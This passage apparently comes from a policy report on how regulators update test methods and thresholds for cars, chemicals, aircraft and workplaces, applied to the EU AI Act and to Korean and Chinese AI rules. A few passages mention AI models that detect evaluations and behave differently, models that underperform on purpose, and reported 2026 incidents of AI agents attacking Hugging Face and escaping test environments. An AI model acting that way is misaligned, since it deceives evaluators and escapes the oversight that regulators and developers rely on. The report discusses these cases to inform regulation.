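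A count of small failures would have its own weaknesses. Unlike a bank, whose losses appear in its accounts, a developer may never learn that a user got past its safeguards, and a model might conceal what it did. Uses of a model are also not independent, because every copy shares the same flaws and one new trick can defeat all of them at once. A good record on small failures would show that the developer understands how its model normally behaves, but it would be much weaker evidence about a rare attack by a skilled group, which the hypothetical cyber law is meant to prevent.

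## Updating official test methods for cars, chemicals, aircraft and workplaces

Regulators of cars, chemicals and aircraft, like those of AI, want evidence before a product goes on sale, and the law specifies which tests count. In all three sectors, the official methods fell behind science or industry. Exposure limits for American workplaces, which are based on old toxicology, also became outdated, and most still apply. The quickest update in these cases took seven months, while some of the exposure limits have been in force for more than 50 years.

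### Cars

In 2007 the EU's Parliament and Council passed Regulation 715/2007, which limits the nitrogen oxides a new car may emit. Its Euro 6 standard sets the limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre. The Commission decides in secondary rules how to test whether a car meets the limit.

For years the official emissions test took place in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed the same gentle sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes. Manufacturers could therefore design a car to do well on the test. *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (CJEU)*, a comment on later litigation, describes Volkswagen engine software with one mode for the laboratory test and another for the road. The cars passed in the laboratory and emitted far more in traffic. An AI model that detects an evaluation creates the same problem, even if no engineer intended it.

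Regulators had long known that the laboratory test was a poor guide to emissions in normal driving when American authorities made the deception public in September 2015. The preamble to the 2007 act suggested measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment, and in January 2011 the Commission set up a group to design such a test. It adopted the procedure in March 2016 and the emission limits in April. The new test took five years to prepare, even though the Commission could adopt it without a new act.

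### The conformity factor

Weather, traffic and driving style all affect an on-road result, and portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's. The Commission therefore gave manufacturers an allowance, called a conformity factor. As DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) explains, the on-road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by this factor:

80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

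The factor would later fall to 1.5, giving a limit of 120 mg/km. According to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*, the Commission allowed the higher figure until 2021 after industry lobbying.

Some allowance for measurement error is reasonable. Suppose portable equipment can be wrong by up to 40 mg/km in either direction. A car that emits exactly 80 could show a reading of 120, and a strict limit of 80 would fail it unfairly. But another car with a reading of 120 could be emitting 160. A limit of 168 is too generous, because a car with that reading passes even though it emits at least 128. The same factor would make the invented cyber law useless by raising its threshold from 20 solved tasks to 42, on a test with only 40.

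Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the new limits. According to Tati's legal commentary, the Commission replied that the factor was a non-essential element, which it could set itself. The court disagreed. Its press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), explains that the Euro 6 limits were an essential element of the 2007 act, so only the legislature could change them. The act also required cars to meet those limits in real driving. Even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, the gap between the new limits and the Euro 6 limits was so large that nobody could tell from the test whether a car met Euro 6.

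The General Court annulled only the limits and left the on-road procedure in place. It kept the limits in effect for up to 12 months after any appeal to give lawmakers time to replace them. This is a sensible remedy for a faulty threshold because manufacturers can keep using the test while lawmakers correct the threshold.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought the General Court had been right, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate Court Advocate General confirms that European Commission illegally modified emission limits*. But in January 2022 the Court of Justice set the ruling aside without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that a city can challenge an EU rule of this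 kind only if the rule directly concerns it. The three cities had argued that EU law stopped them from banning cars that had passed the test. The Court of Justice read that law as protecting the sale and registration of cars, not their later use, so the cities could still restrict traffic and the limits did not directly concern them.

The looser limits stayed in force throughout the six-year dispute, and the Court of Justice has not decided whether the Commission had the power to set them. Drafters of an AI act can avoid this uncertainty by stating how much measurement error the regulator may allow for, and whether a doubtful result counts for or against the developer.

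### Chemicals

The EU's main chemicals act, REACH, requires companies to submit data on the substances they make or import, such as their toxicity. Companies must normally use either the test methods in the annex to Regulation 440/2008, a secondary rule that the Commission can amend, or other international methods that the Commission or the EU's chemicals agency recognises. Most of the methods began as test guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries that regularly revises its guidelines.

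The European Commission used to copy the full text of each test method into the annex. When the OECD revised a guideline, the Commission had to rewrite the matching chapter, as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1390* (2019) did for one chapter on animal testing.

This left parts of the annex years behind. The OECD revised its guideline on measuring density in 2012, but the annex apparently kept an older text until March 2023, when the Commission replaced it with a reference to the 2012 guideline. The same amendment removed two animal tests, one of which covered two generations of animals, and added methods that use cells, according to CIRS Group's *EU Vigorously Advances Animal Testing Alternatives, OECD 416 and UDS Removed*. An outdated list can therefore lead to more animal deaths as well as less accurate results.

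Since 2023, the annex has opened with tables that cite guidelines by number and year, as the European Commission's *ANHANG VO (EU) 2023/464* (2023), the German text of the amended annex, shows. The Commission no longer has to copy out a method to adopt it, and it amended the annex again in 2024 and 2025. But each amendment still has to go through the full procedure. The Council received a draft annex in July 2025, according to the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *ANNEX to the Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX* (2025). The consultancy APA Engineering reports that an amendment took effect in early January 2026. If that amendment came from the July draft, as it appears to have done, the last stage alone took almost six months.

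Non-EU countries that apply EU law wait even longer for updated test methods. Norway applies EU chemicals rules through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the 2023 amendment was added to the EEA Agreement nine months after its publication in the EU, according to Europalov's *Forsøksmetoder knyttet til kjemikalieforordningen (REACH)* (2023).

### Fixed and dynamic references

A fixed reference names one edition of a document, such as "OECD Test Guideline 109 (2012)". A dynamic reference means whichever edition is current, so a new edition has legal effect as soon as its author publishes it. The EU's references to OECD guidelines are fixed. The Commission does not have to copy a guideline's text into its rule, but if the OECD revises the guideline, the rule still refers to the old edition until the Commission amends it.

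A UK government (2024) rule on applications to approve active substances, such as those in disinfectants, takes a middle course. An applicant may use a revised test method that is not yet in Regulation 440/2008 if the authority agrees. The table shows how all three approaches would apply to the protocol in the invented cyber law.

| Reference | Wording | When a new edition of CY-1 appears |
|---|---|---|
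| Fixed | "CY-1, March 2026 edition" | Developers must keep using the old edition until the regulator amends the rule. |
| Dynamic | "CY-1, latest edition" | Developers must use the new edition at once. |
| Fixed, with consent | "CY-1, March 2026 edition, or a later edition that the regulator accepts" | Developers may use the new edition as soon as the regulator agrees. |

A dynamic reference reduces the adoption time almost to zero, but it also lets the body that writes CY-1 change developers' legal duties without the government's agreement. If developers dominate that body, they can loosen their own test. An American court might also object to a private body holding this power.

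The British approach gives the regulator control without requiring a full amendment. It works well when firms prefer the new edition of a test, for instance because it is cheaper or harms fewer animals. But an AI developer whose model would fail the new edition has no reason to ask for it, so for AI tests the regulator also needs a quick way to withdraw the old edition.

The cyber law's secondary rule refers to "the regulator's current list", a dynamic reference to a document that the regulator itself writes. This allows updates nearly as fast as a dynamic reference to a private protocol would, without giving any outside body power over the law.

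Citing a fixed version of a test method does little harm when the method lasts. The EU's 2023 tables still cite OECD guidelines from 1995 for measuring melting and boiling points. A two-year delay in adopting a method matters little if the method stays useful for 28 years, but it would exceed the useful life of SWE-bench Verified, an AI coding benchmark.

### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of new aeroplanes. Acts of Congress authorise it to set minimum safety standards, and those for small aeroplanes are in secondary rules called Part 23. Industry technical standards now supply most of the detail.

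The FAA's old Part 23 set detailed design requirements based on an aeroplane's weight and engine type. This worked while light aeroplanes were simple, but when manufacturers began to build high-performance ones, the FAA tightened its requirements. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that some of the stricter requirements also ended up applying to simple aeroplanes. Weight had become a poor proxy for complexity, much as training compute has become a poor proxy for what an AI model can do.

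Because new technology fitted the old rules badly, manufacturers often needed an exemption or special conditions to use it. This took time and made costs hard to predict, so companies tended to avoid new designs. An FAA advisory committee concluded that the detailed rules were a major barrier to equipment that would make aeroplanes safer.

The FAA took nine years to replace its airworthiness standards for small airplanes. It began a study in 2008, set up a committee in 2011 and started the rulemaking in September 2013. Two months later, Congress ordered it to finish by December 2015. The FAA published the final rule a year late, in December 2016, and put it into effect in August 2017 to give engineers time to prepare. The vast majority of commenters supported the change, so opposition does not explain the delay.

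The new Part 23 sets general safety objectives. A manufacturer can show that a design meets them by following a standard that the FAA has accepted as a "means of compliance" or by proposing its own method. The accepted standards come from ASTM International, whose committee on small aircraft includes manufacturers and works with the FAA.

The FAA reviews ASTM's standards before accepting them. In its first notice, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), it approved 63 means of compliance based on 30 standards, 17 of them with its own changes. It also pointed out gaps. For example, the standards did not cover a powered trim system that runs out of control, so a manufacturer using powered trim had to add another method, which could come from the old Part 23. Protocols in the invented cyber law work similarly, with experts drafting them and the regulator accepting or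 refusing them.

Under the 2018 notice, the FAA automatically accepts a standard that ASTM has renewed without technical changes or edited without changing its meaning, but technical revisions "will not be automatically accepted". An AI regulator could likewise require approval for changing the number of attempts in a protocol but not for correcting a typing error.

Since 2017, ASTM has published several revisions of F3264, its main specification, which lists the other standards. The table shows when ASTM published each edition and when the FAA accepted it, for the five editions where both dates are known.

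| Edition | ASTM publication | FAA acceptance | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3264-17 | 1 September 2017 | 11 May 2018 | 8 |
| F3264-21 | 31 July 2021 | 11 March 2022 | 7 |
| F3264-23 | 31 December 2022 | 29 May 2024 | 17 |
| F3264-24 | 15 July 2024 | 20 May 2025 | 10 |
| F3264-25 | 1 November 2025 | 18 November 2026 | 13 |

The average lag is about 11 months, compared with nine years for the rule itself. Acceptance is faster partly because it does not create a binding rule. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) describes itself as guidance and took effect on the day of publication. In 2018 the FAA accepted the standards before inviting comments.

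Even so, the accepted edition is usually out of date. It is the latest edition for only about five of the 28 months from July 2024 to November 2026. This matters less than it would for a binding test, since a manufacturer can ask to use something newer. For a test as short-lived as SWE-bench Verified, an 11-month lag would take up most of the period in which the test is useful.

The newest designs fall outside this system. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) states that the accepted methods are for traditional aeroplanes and that novel designs need separate evaluation. For aeroplanes with electric propulsion, for example, an FAA division decides the criteria for some systems and how a manufacturer can meet them. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025) is similarly limited to standards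 that the ASTM committee considers mature.

This is a serious problem for AI because the newest models most need testing. An AI regulator that copied Part 23 would have to judge many leading models individually. That may be feasible while only a few companies build them, but the regulator would need staff as capable as the FAA's engineers.

### Workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. It also lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set binding standards, including limits on workers' exposure to chemicals. These limits are thresholds rather than test methods, but they also go out of date when toxicologists find harm at lower doses.

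Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without public comment, and in 1971 the new agency used this shortcut to adopt exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals. Any later change had to go through the full procedure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the vast majority of the industry standards behind OSHA's rules had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite decades of technical progress.

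A legislature writing an AI act could easily repeat this mistake. If it is in a hurry, it might let the regulator adopt existing protocols at once but require full rulemaking to replace them. The first protocols would then stay in force after they stopped being useful. The act should make removing a protocol at least as easy as adopting one.

GAO also found that the 58 significant new standards and updates OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months from the first public step to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal, so a shorter comment period would not have solved the delay.

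OSHA spent much of that time gathering evidence. Courts require it to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry the standard affects. OSHA's staff collect some of the data by visiting workplaces, usually only where the employer agrees, and a survey takes at least a year to design and get approved. Experts and officials also told GAO that priorities shifted and that OSHA had become wary after losing in court.

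These delays can lead to deaths. According to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, a federal safety board recommended a rule on explosive dust. Two years after that recommendation, while OSHA was still struggling with the procedure, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers.

OSHA finished the fastest of the 58 standards in 15 months. It was an attempt to update the old exposure limits, and it covered 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and the old limits returned. Some of the experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to let OSHA revise outdated limits as a group, with industry standards as support. An AI act should allow group revisions from the start, because one discovery, such as a better way to elicit a model's abilities, could make many thresholds obsolete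 at once.

OSHA could also issue emergency standards, but by 2012 it had not done so since 1983 because it found it too hard to compile the evidence the act requires. An emergency power to suspend an AI test should therefore require only modest evidence, such as proof that the answers have leaked.

GAO's figures offer some support for setting deadlines, although financial agencies have often missed theirs. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The deadlines probably explain only part of the difference, since Congress also exempted OSHA from some procedural steps for at least three of the nine.

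A duty to review standards regularly may also help. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that such a duty had made it easier to set standards for air pollutants. OSHA's act contains no such duty, and EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took 50% longer than the EPA to set a standard. But that implies the EPA still took about five years.

OSHA can cite employers under the act's general duty when it has no suitable standard. In 2009 it cited a large retailer under that duty after a crowd of holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death. An AI regulator will need the same option when none of its listed test protocols works, which is another reason not to make passing a test conclusive proof of compliance.

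### Adoption times and triggers

All four cases involve a method or limit that went out of date, so they probably overstate how long updates usually take. Some of the times are counted from a new technical edition and others from the start of work on a rule, so they are not exactly comparable. The differences in time between the cases are still large enough to be informative. New editions of the aircraft standards reached manufacturers fastest, because each edition gave the FAA a routine reason to act and the FAA could accept it with only a notice.

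| Case | Adoption time | What triggered revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: on-road emissions test | About 5 years from the working group to the rule | A known gap between laboratory and road results, then the Volkswagen scandal |
| Chemicals: density test | More than 10 years from the OECD's revision to the EU's reference | A batch of amendments to the annex |
| Aircraft: Part 23 | 9 years from the first study; 4 years from the start of rulemaking | Complaints about cost and delay, then an act of Congress |
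| Aircraft: ASTM specification | 7 to 17 months per edition | A new edition from ASTM |
| Workplaces: OSHA standards | 93 months on average | Petitions, research or inspections, and sometimes an order from Congress or a court |
| Workplaces: exposure limits of 1971 | Mostly unchanged; the 1989 update took 15 months, but a court struck it down | OSHA's own decision to update the limits together |

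## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications, and to a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The standards were so late that the legislature postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. Independent experts wrote the code in just over nine months, and the duties on the most capable general-purpose models took effect on time.

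### The layers of the Act

The Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The table shows how the Act's layers of rules work for these models and for high-risk systems.

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Article 55: evaluate the model with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" and reduce its risks | Articles 8 to 15: essential requirements, such as managing risks |
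| Scope | Models above 10^25 operations and others that the Commission designates | Uses listed in Annex III, and AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I |
| Main source of detail | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
| Effect of following it | Providers can rely on it, but it creates no presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| Fallback | Common rules (Article 56) | Common specifications (Article 41) |
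| Start of duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Zenner's *The AI Act*, a guide to the Commission's tasks that predates the 2026 amendments, counts eight delegated acts, nine implementing acts and 22 other documents, such as guidelines and templates. That is far fewer than the 430 or so mandates in EU financial law. Zenner still expected the Commission to struggle to meet its deadlines, because it was slow to build up the AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models.

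The Commission has wide powers over which models the law covers. It can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and revise the criteria for designating further models. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act, a month longer than usual, and either can extend this by another three. With four weeks for public comment, a new threshold would normally take four to seven months after drafting. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this.

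The Commission has much less power over how developers test. Zenner lists no power that lets it simply prescribe a protocol for Article 55. It can adopt implementing acts to set common rules if it finds the code of practice inadequate, and common specifications if no suitable harmonised standard exists. It can also adopt implementing acts on how it will evaluate models itself, including how it selects independent experts, and on the procedure for fining providers.

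Until July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, giving it general validity across the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act that month, removed this power. According to its preamble, approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking account of the member states' views, and publishes its assessment. This should bring revised codes into use faster. It also means that a provider can follow the code in full and still be found to have broken the law.

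The essential requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, Article 9 requires that the risk left after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable". A standard could specify who makes that judgement and how. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) think the standards are unlikely to contain numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI products are too varied and too new. Firms that follow the standards will therefore still need experts to interpret them.

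### From request to Official Journal

A harmonised standard goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, stating which parts of the law to cover and by when. They can refuse, but they usually accept, even if they doubt that they can meet the date.
2. A committee drafts the standard. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and Cenelec. Those bodies do not pay its experts, who must reach consensus before a draft can move on.
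3. National standards bodies vote and comment on the complete draft. Their comments often conflict, and the drafters may drop disputed material, which can leave part of the request unmet.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote. A rejection can lead to another round of drafting.
5. CEN and Cenelec publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the request and the Act, then cites it in the Official Journal by implementing act. The presumption of conformity starts only at this point.

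JTC 21 had a head start. It first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act and almost two years before the Commission adopted its request. Pouget and colleagues trace how the expected finish then moved:

| Date | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 30 April 2025, the date in the Commission's request |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
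| April 2025 | Partly in 2026 |
| May 2025 | Most standards shortly after 2 August 2026; full coverage much later |

During nine months of work, from August 2024 to May 2025, the committee's expected completion date slipped by at least seven months. The committee missed the deadline in the Commission's request, but missing it had no automatic consequence. In June 2025 the Commission adopted a revised request with a deadline of 31 August 2025, although the committee's internal timeline, according to press reports, ran a year beyond that.

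The standards were still late when the legislature amended the Act in July 2026, five years after JTC 21's first meeting. Pouget and colleagues wanted firms to have them nearly a year before the duties applied, which under the new dates would mean by around the end of 2026. The amending regulation sets no deadline for finishing the standards. Its preamble says only that the Commission should ensure supporting measures are ready "in due time".

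This route would be too slow for test protocols even if everyone kept to the schedule. The original plan allowed 23 months from request to delivery, not counting the Commission's final check, while SWE-bench Verified was useful for 18 months. The current standards cover only high-risk systems, but the Commission may request others for general-purpose models, and those would go through the same six steps.

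### How late standards postponed the law

The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The regulation moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble attributes the postponement to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

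Under the Act, these duties were due to apply whether or not standards were ready. A provider could have worked out its own way to meet the essential requirements, but that is expensive and uncertain, and thousands of firms would have had to do it separately. When it became clear that the standards would miss the start date, the legislature had to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing them at a much higher cost than it had planned. In practice, this lets whoever writes the technical details decide when the duties begin.

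The 16-month delay also has a permanent effect, because systems first sold during it may never have to comply. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date is exempt from the requirements unless its provider later changes the design significantly. According to the amending regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit before that date can go on selling the same model afterwards. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

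Some of the firms that gain from the delay can help write the standards. Anyone who wanted to delay the law could prolong an argument in a drafting group, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because the discussions are confidential. The committee also lost nothing by missing its deadline. However, there is no evidence that anyone stalled deliberately. Standards bodies were also late with standards for medical devices and radio equipment, and unpaid experts writing the first standards for a new field had plenty of legitimate reasons to be slow.

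Common specifications were supposed to prevent this. The Commission could have written them as interim rules, but by July 2025 it had not said that it would, and a year later the preamble listed them as late. Because a fallback that still has to be written can also be late, an AI act would be safer with a simple interim protocol ready on the day the duty starts, which a better one can later replace.

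The legislature has also relaxed the Commission's own deadlines. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026 for the plans that providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Five months after that date, the legislature replaced the binding template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

### The code of practice

Work on the code for general-purpose models began at the end of September 2024, with about a thousand participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. They did not need national standards bodies to agree, which probably saved a lot of time.

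The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It requires state-of-the-art evaluations of what a model can do and tends to do, but doesn't specify benchmarks or passing scores. Providers must elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already known to be safe or they cannot find any. Each provider writes its own safety framework, including the levels of risk at which it will act.

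Suppose the developer from the invented cyber law signed the code and gave its model one attempt at each of the 40 tasks in CY-1. A single attempt would almost certainly not satisfy the code, because a real attacker can try again. But the code doesn't specify how many attempts are enough. If the developer chose three, then to object, the AI Office would have to argue that careful evaluators now use more.

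The phrase "state of the art" works like a dynamic reference, except that it points to good practice in general instead of a named document. When evaluators find a better way to elicit a model's abilities, the duty becomes stricter without anyone editing the text, so the adoption time is close to zero. However, providers have no official document that defines the current state of the art, and experts may disagree about it. The code was quick to write partly because it left out this definition, the hardest detail.

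The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code but sets no date for one. Since July 2026, revising the code's text has required only the Commission's published assessment, so a revision could plausibly take months. But if a revision took as long as the original code did, it would take longer than OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in another way.

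In practice, the code may set the standard even for providers that haven't signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Commission judges non-signatories this way, they have more freedom over how they comply than over what they must achieve. This could also give them grounds to sue, since the Court of Justice looks at whether firms must follow a text in practice, whatever the text is called.

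### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A provider with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

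The European Commission used its investigatory powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

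If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. This power is important because the Act names no testing protocol, and the regulator can check the quality of a developer's tests by repeating them. The Commission has recruited scientific help for this. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement.

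The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and similar incidents at Anthropic, made enforcement urgent. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warning that competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough.

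It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still being tested. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope, and some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the rules do not apply during testing, but they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. That reading would help the Commission respond to an escape but would not let it demand better precautions beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a broader argument from people familiar with the matter, who said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

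Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, it had not publicly accused either company of a breach.

The Commission has also been writing secondary rules on enforcement. The amending regulation gave the AI Office powers over AI systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. It set a five-year limit for imposing fines and left the Commission to specify which actions interrupt that period. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under a draft of October 2026, any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten. Companies would see the AI Office's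 file only through outside advisers. Several groups commented on the draft, including the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft covers procedure and does not specify how to test models.

The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Virkkunen also spoke of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend doing so, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such guidance could fill much of the gap the code leaves.

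### Objections to the Act's design

Critics of the standards route object most to the influence of industry. Pouget and colleagues record complaints that rich technology companies dominate the committees and that the process is closed to outsiders. Anyone can in principle take part through a national body, but these bodies typically charge a fee, and most experts need an employer who will pay for their time and travel. Defenders can point to the rules requiring experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, the national votes and the Commission's final check. These safeguards make it harder to pass a bad standard, but they do little to prevent delays, and each adds a step. Paying independent experts to take part would help with both problems, and many of the groups the Commission consulted on reform have asked for more funding.

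Companies complain more about uncertainty. A provider can sign the code, follow it and still be unsure whether its tests meet the state of the art, because the code creates no presumption of conformity. Some of this uncertainty is useful because it discourages providers from relying on outdated tests. The uncertainty about whether the Act covers models in testing has no such benefit. The legislature could have settled that question in a sentence, but a court may now have to settle it after years of litigation.

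The opposite complaint is that a voluntary code is too weak, because a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did. The Commission answers that the duties bind everyone and that the code is only one way to meet them. This is legally correct, but without named testing protocols, the AI Office must show case by case that a provider's testing fell short. It cannot write common rules to make this easier while it considers the code adequate, even if one provider ignores the code.

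Researchers and civil-society groups therefore urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her advice suits the design of the Act, because a general duty becomes clearer each time a regulator applies it. If the regulator published a decision that a named provider had made too few attempts or used tools that were too weak, other providers would learn more about the state of the art from it than they do from the code.

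## South Korea and China

South Korea's AI act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the president signed one day before the act took effect. The act and decree require developers to assess risks but don't specify any tests. China's national standard on generative AI prescribes testing in much more detail. It sets the number of test questions, the sample size and the pass rate, and recommends that companies update the questions every month. But most of those questions test for prohibited content, not dangerous abilities.

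### The layers of the Korean act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026 (the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*). Article 32, which covers the largest models, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for managing them, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026).

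| Layer | Who can change it | What it adds on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | The duties in Article 32 |
| Presidential decree | The president, on the ministry's draft | The compute threshold and further conditions |
| Ministerial notice | The minister | Details of the criteria and of the safety measures |
| Guidelines | The ministry | How the ministry reads the duties |

The act also regulates "high-impact" AI, which it defines by ten areas of use, such as drinking water, medical devices and loan decisions. A decree may add other areas that significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, according to the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

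### Conditions that only narrow the law

A model falls under Article 32 if it meets all three conditions: its training used at least 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's figure), it uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), the September 2025 draft decree had instead combined the compute threshold with criteria that the minister would publish, taking account of technical progress and risk.

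In both versions, the extra conditions can only exempt models that already meet the compute threshold. This is a weakness, because a developer that builds a dangerous model with less compute has no obligations under Article 32, even if the minister considers the model dangerous. In the EU, the Commission could designate that model individually, whereas the Korean government would have to lower the threshold for every developer. If compute stopped being a useful measure, even a new decree might not be enough, because the act itself defines these models by their cumulative computation, according to Financial News (2026).

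A test protocol would fit best in the ministerial notice, which the minister can change without the president's involvement. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft notice on how to identify, assess and mitigate risks and manage incidents.

### How long the decree took

The ministry released its first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025, after more than 70 rounds of consultation. The formal comment period ran 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December (Asia Business Daily, *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*). Two days after it closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The president signed it on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *President signed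 Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

Adoption took four and a half months from the first public draft, about a third of the time the EU needed to adopt its thresholds for computer incidents in finance. It took almost 13 months from the passage of the act. Firms had only a day between the signing and the start of their duties, though they had seen the draft months earlier.

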